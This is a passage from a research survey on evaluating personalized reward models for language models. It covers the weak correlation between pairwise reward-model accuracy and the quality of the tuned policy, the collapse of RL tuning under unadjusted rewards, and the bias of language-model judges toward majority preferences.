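which is 0.6 for four responses and 1.8 for sixteen.

Raj tuned a language model on PRISM with reinforcement learning, using either ordinary rewards or rewards that PEBS had adjusted to each rater's scale. With ordinary rewards, performance collapsed once the model's divergence from the original reached 1, which is about as far as picking the best of six or seven responses would move it. Performance did not collapse with the adjusted rewards. PEBS almost never changes which of two responses scores higher, so pair accuracy could not have predicted this difference.

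*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already reported a weak positive correlation between the accuracy of ordinary reward models and the quality of the policies, meaning the language models tuned on them. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies, and the strength of the correlation depended on how the researchers measured accuracy.

Rezk and colleagues studied the personalized case in 2025, using a benchmark called Pref-LaMP. According to Raj, they found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.08 to 0.31 between a reward model's accuracy on pairs and the accuracy of the resulting policy. Without ties, a tau of 0.08 means that the more accurate of two reward models gives the better policy 54 percent of the time, and a tau of 0.31 means 66 percent. The correlation could be low partly because the reward models were close in accuracy, which would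 let small measurement errors change their ranking. But developers choosing between the methods in the accuracy table face the same problem, since Lee and colleagues' trained models all scored within about 3 points of one another on PRISM.

Ma and colleagues report that scores on their benchmark correlate with policy quality much more strongly than scores on earlier benchmarks do. But they judged the policies by the same kind of personal criteria that defined the benchmark's correct answers, which would raise the correlation whether or not users liked the responses.

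### Who judges the new responses

A recorded dataset contains a user's choices between old responses, but the user is no longer available to judge new responses produced with a reward model. Bose and colleagues point out that researchers usually use a language model as the judge instead, and that such judges tend to favor majority tastes. If most people like sources and one user dislikes them, the judge may give a lower score to a response without sources, even though it suits that user. Lee and colleagues found that Variational Reward Factorization also did best when they used reward models to pick the best of several responses for PRISM users, even those with only three to five recorded pairs. This supports the accuracy results, but the users did not see the selected responses.

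In the tests of PReF and FSPO, people compared the new personalized responses only with unpersonalized ones. Kirk and colleagues' follow-up to PRISM also included a model tuned on everyone's ratings, and personal tuning was only marginally better.

There is even less evidence on later behavior. No published study seems to have estimated user weights from a few comparisons and then tracked whether people keep using the resulting assistant.
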